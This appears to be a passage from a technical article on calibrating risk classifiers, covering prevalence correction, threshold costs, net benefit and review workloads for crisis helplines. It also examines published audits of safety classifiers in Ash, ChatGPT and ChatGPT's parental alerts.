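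Fezzi fitted the function on each half of the trials and applied it to the other half, so no trial helped to recalibrate its own forecast. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of trials in the full test set. Those answers have infinite logits, so Fezzi first limited all forecasts to between 0.005 and 0.995. On the original label, Gemini's AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.856 after scaling, probably because the two halves went through different functions.

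The comparison slightly favours the recalibrated models, because they learned the completion rate from trials in the same test set, while the constant used the rate of about 97.5% among older trials. A constant of 94.1% would have scored 0.056, and DeepSeek's 0.055 is barely better. The forecasts also drew on leaked enrolment figures and on the models' memory of the trials. The table is therefore good evidence that Platt scaling corrects the models' probabilities, but weak evidence that the models can forecast trials.

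### Recalibrating without seeing the scores

A developer can recalibrate even a commercial model that hides its probabilities. The developer can add a constant to the "yes" logit and see from the model's answer whether the score is above a chosen threshold. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* uses one such check per labelled example, each with a random threshold. The developer can then use the answers and labels to estimate the log loss at any temperature, and choose the temperature with the lowest estimate.

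The obvious version of this estimate shrinks to zero as the temperature grows, whatever the data, so minimising it tends to produce temperatures that push all the scores towards 0.5. The researchers corrected this by measuring the loss relative to a constant score of 0.5. They also drew most thresholds from near 0 and 1, because confident errors contribute the most to the log loss.

They tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 1,024 questions for the fit. One check per question recovered over 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling. Reconstructing each hidden score from repeated checks took five or six checks per question to do as well. The researchers have no proof that the fitted temperature approaches the right one as data accumulate. Their 1,024 questions are also more than four times the size of the helpline's training set. The same construction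 works for other smooth, order-preserving functions, including Platt scaling.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

A model can be well calibrated where it was developed and badly calibrated elsewhere, simply because positive cases are rarer there. Bayes' rule gives the correction. For a transcript $x$ in a population where the prevalence is $\pi$,

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x)}{P(\text{no} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{yes})}{P(x \mid \text{no})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

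The ratio after the equals sign, known as the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the transcript is of positive calls than of negative ones. If the new service's positive calls resemble the old positive calls, and its negative calls the old negative ones, this ratio is the same in both places. Only the last factor changes, from the old odds to the odds at the new prevalence $\pi'$. Taking logarithms gives a simple rule:

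$$\text{logit}(s') = \text{logit}(s) + \ln\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a model trained at 30% prevalence gives a call a calibrated score of 0.80, and 1% of calls to the service are high risk, the adjusted probability is 0.086. The log odds of 0.80 are 1.386. The odds of high risk are 0.4286 at the old prevalence and 0.0101 at the new one, and the natural log of the new odds divided by the old is −3.748. Adding this to 1.386 gives −2.362, which is the log odds of 0.086. The same adjustment lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.70.

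The rule assumes that only the prevalence has changed, which can easily be false at a helpline. Suppose that adding back the short calls that Ma and colleagues left out, many of them wrong numbers, lowered the prevalence from 30% to 10%. The rule would cut a score of 0.80 to 0.51. But if the model scores wrong numbers near zero, adding them doesn't change the group of calls that score 0.80. 80% of those calls are still high risk, so the correction makes the scores worse.

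The service's operators also need to know the prevalence among their own calls. If they label 500 random calls and find 5 that are high risk, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.3%. Over that interval, a score of 0.80 could have a corrected value anywhere from 0.04 to 0.18.

### What balancing the training data does

Many developers deliberately change the prevalence in their training data. When positives are rare, they duplicate positive examples (oversampling), discard negative ones (undersampling) or create new positives by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE) until half of the data is positive. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested all three methods on ten medical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. The median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, and the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

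If balancing only changes the prevalence, the rule above predicts the size of the damage. A model trained at 50% needs its logits shifted by the log odds of the true prevalence. The calibration intercept, which measures the shift that the scores need, should then be close to that number. It is, in these four cases from the study:

| Outcome | Prevalence | AUC, original / undersampled | Intercept, original | Intercept, undersampled | Shift predicted by the rule |
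|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | 0.83 / 0.83 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.18 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | 4.6% | 0.89 / 0.88 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −3.03 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | 0.83 / 0.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.82 |

A developer who has undersampled can therefore undo most of the harm with one addition. Liu found the same but reports that the correction fails after SMOTE, because the synthetic examples also change what a positive case looks like. After SMOTE, the developer needs labelled data and Platt scaling or isotonic regression. No correction recovers the data that undersampling discards, and the helpline would have to discard about 95 of its 166 negative training calls to reach an equal mix.

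The habit persists partly because few people check its effect on probabilities. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found that none of the 71 experimental studies it covered reported a calibration measure. It also cites simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the damage. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and moving the threshold to get the desired sensitivity. They tested only a 1:1 mix, so milder rebalancing may do less harm.

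### Does calibration carry over to a new source?

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined this question with a different kind of transcript, the logs of ten AI coding agents working on 500 programming tasks. A classifier read the beginning of each log and predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail. It made a decision when its probability for either outcome passed 0.95, which would let an evaluator stop the run early and save money. Cao trained the classifier on logs from nine agents, recalibrated it with Platt scaling on other logs from the same nine, and applied it to the tenth.

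For the agent gpt-5-mini, the classifier predicted success in 235 runs with an average probability of 0.97, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. Cao corrected the scores with the prevalence rule, using each agent's true success rate. Across all agents, average overconfidence fell from 0.106 to 0.042 for predictions of failure but barely changed for predictions of success, from 0.019 to 0.017. For predictions of success on gpt-5-mini's runs, it fell only from 0.186 to 0.142. The test favoured the rule, because a service would not know the true success rates in advance.

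Most agents did not have this problem. For each pair of agents, Cao also trained a classifier without data from either one and compared its errors on the two. The median difference was 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure, both below the 0.05 that Cao had set in advance as the sign of a general problem. Only two combinations of agent and prediction stayed badly calibrated in every check, and neither recurred on a second benchmark. This is a reason for helplines to test calibration on labelled calls from each service that adopts a model, because a good average over several services could hide one where a score of 0.97 corresponds to an observed rate of 78%.

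### What a flag means when positives are rare

Prevalence also changes the meaning of a yes/no flag. The helpline's English model had a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 85.7%. If both stay the same, 1,000 calls would produce these results:

| Prevalence | High-risk calls found | High-risk calls missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 267 | 33 | 100 | 73% |
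| 10% | 89 | 11 | 129 | 41% |
| 5% | 44 | 6 | 136 | 25% |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 141 | 6% |

A flag multiplies the odds of high risk by 0.889 / 0.143, or 6.2, at any prevalence. At 30% prevalence the odds rise from 0.43 to 2.7, and at 1% they rise from 0.010 to 0.063. The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because most calls in every row are negative.

The 6% predictive value is uncertain, mainly because the specificity comes from only 42 negative calls. The 95% interval for specificity runs from 72.2% to 93.3%, which gives a predictive value between 3% and 12% at 1% prevalence. A flag with a predictive value of 6% can still be useful for adding calls to a supervisor's list, but it would be a very poor basis for sending an ambulance.

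### The threshold as a price

Every threshold implies a judgement about costs. Suppose a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a missed high-risk caller costs $C_M$, and a call has a probability $p$ of being high risk. Leaving it unflagged costs $p\,C_M$ on average, and flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_F$. Flagging is the better choice when $p$ exceeds

$$t = \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Using a threshold of 0.5 implies that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, while 0.05 implies that a miss is 19 times as bad. The yes/no answers that Ma and colleagues report amount to a threshold of about 0.5, which doesn't fit their view that a miss is far worse than an unnecessary review.

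The formula requires probabilities calibrated to the service's own prevalence. Suppose 5% of a service's calls are high risk and it wants to review every call with at least a 5% chance of being high risk. If the model's scores are calibrated for 30% prevalence, a corrected score of 0.05 corresponds to an original score of 0.30. The developer can either correct all the scores and use a threshold of 0.05, or keep the original scores and lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.30. Both select the same calls.

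Net benefit, the measure that Thomas used for German crisis chats, turns this into a way to compare classifiers:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last factor is the weight of a false alarm relative to a found caller. On the 60 test calls, the English model's answers gave 16 true and 6 false positives. At $t = 0.10$, a false alarm has one ninth the weight of a found caller, so the net benefit is 16/60 − (6/60 × 1/9), or 0.256. Flagging all 60 calls gives 18/60 − (42/60 × 1/9), or 0.222, and flagging none gives zero, so the model is worth using at this threshold.

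At $t = 0.05$ the result reverses, and flagging everyone has a slightly higher net benefit (0.263) than the model (0.261). Flagging everyone finds 2 more high-risk callers than the model but raises 36 more false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Many helpline managers would put that ratio far higher. The model might beat both options with a lower threshold, but we can't check this from the published counts because they cover only its yes/no answers.

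### Reviews per week

Before a helpline adopts such a tool, Ma and colleagues recommend telling staff how many extra reviews to expect. If the sensitivity and specificity hold at a service with 500 calls a week, 5% of them high risk, the model would flag about 90 calls. Of these, 22 would be high risk, and the model would miss about 3 other high-risk calls. At ten minutes each, reviewing the flagged calls would take 15 hours. Reviewing every call would take 83 hours but miss none of the high-risk ones.

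At $t = 0.05$, the model's net benefit in this service is 0.037 per call, or 18.7 per week, which is equivalent to finding 18.7 high-risk callers a week with no false alarms. Flagging everyone has a net benefit of zero because the threshold equals the prevalence. Compared with flagging everyone, the model avoids 407 unnecessary reviews a week but misses about 2.8 high-risk callers. Each missed caller counts as much as 19 unnecessary reviews at this threshold, so the net reduction is 354 reviews a week.

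Staff should also know that the weekly number of reviews could be anywhere from 54 to 154, because the specificity could be anywhere from 72.2% to 93.3%. This range doesn't include the ordinary variation between weeks. Running the model for a month without showing anyone its flags would narrow the range a lot and need no new labels.

Some services will set the threshold by capacity instead. If supervisors have time for 40 reviews a week, they can take the 40 calls with the highest scores. If the lowest corrected score among those calls is 0.30, the service leaves calls with nearly a 30% chance of high risk unreviewed, which is reasonable only if a miss is at most a little more than twice as bad as a false alarm. A service that considers a miss worse than that has a reason to add supervisors, but it needs calibrated scores to make this comparison.

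### Deployed systems and the errors outsiders can measure

Companies already run classifiers like these on conversations with their AI systems, but they publish little about the classifiers' errors. The most detailed account is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, the mental-health chatbot they studied. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot itself can give users a crisis number, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources.

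Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations from consenting users and had another language model, the judge, check each one four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The judge flagged 800, of which the classifier had also flagged 456. Clinical psychologists read the other 344, found risk in 80, and confirmed that the chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those. The remaining three, all about self-harm, had received none. The team reports this as a false negative rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800, and calls it a lower bound.

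A false negative rate should divide the misses by the number of conversations that truly contained risk, and the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800. Excluding those, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%. It would be higher if some of the classifier's 456 detections were wrong, which nobody checked. The classifier alone missed at least 80 of the 536, or 15%, but the chatbot's own replies made up for nearly all of these misses.

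The larger gap is that no clinician read the 19,200 conversations the judge did not flag. The judge's standard was also stricter for half of the sample, where it flagged a conversation only if at least three of the four readings agreed. If the judge and the classifier overlook the same indirect ways of talking about suicide, the audit could not have found those cases. Even if clinicians had read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations at random and found no misses, there could still have been up to about 57 among the 19,200. The article's claim of no missed suicide risk in 20,000 conversations is therefore too strong. The article also did not measure false alarms.

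*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and will publish its first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, in early 2027. OpenAI published this count without a rate, so it can't show how many referrals were justified or how many dangerous users the company missed. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. If one in a million, or about 1,000 people, were planning serious violence, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 900 of them along with about a million other users. With a prevalence that low, a flag can only start a review, and who gets referred depends on the quality of the later steps.

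Outsiders can test some of this. Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, tested the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. Its Youth AI Safety Institute reported the results in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). Testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message.

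Thirteen accounts is a small sample but enough for a rough limit. If each account had a 21% or higher chance of triggering an alert, the chance that none of the thirteen did would be less than 5%. The test can't show why no alerts were sent. OpenAI may require a history to avoid alarming parents over a single message. That would be a decision about the threshold, and it would work badly for a teenager who opens a new account during a crisis.

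Testers of this kind know the right answer because they wrote the conversation, but they don't know how closely their conversations resemble real ones, or how common real cases are. That determines which error rates each side can measure:

| Error rate | Outside testers | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on scripted risky conversations | Yes | Yes |
| False alarms on scripted harmless conversations | Yes | Yes |
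| Share of real flags that are correct | No | Yes, by reviewing flagged conversations |
| Misses among real users | No | Only by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations |
| Later harm to users | No | Rarely, since it seldom learns what happened |

When risk is rare, a simple random sample is an inefficient way to measure misses among real users, because reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations. A company can instead sample most heavily just below the threshold and more lightly among the lowest scores, then weight each reviewed conversation by how many it represents. Reviewers must still read some of the lowest-scoring conversations, since those include the cases where the classifier was confidently wrong.
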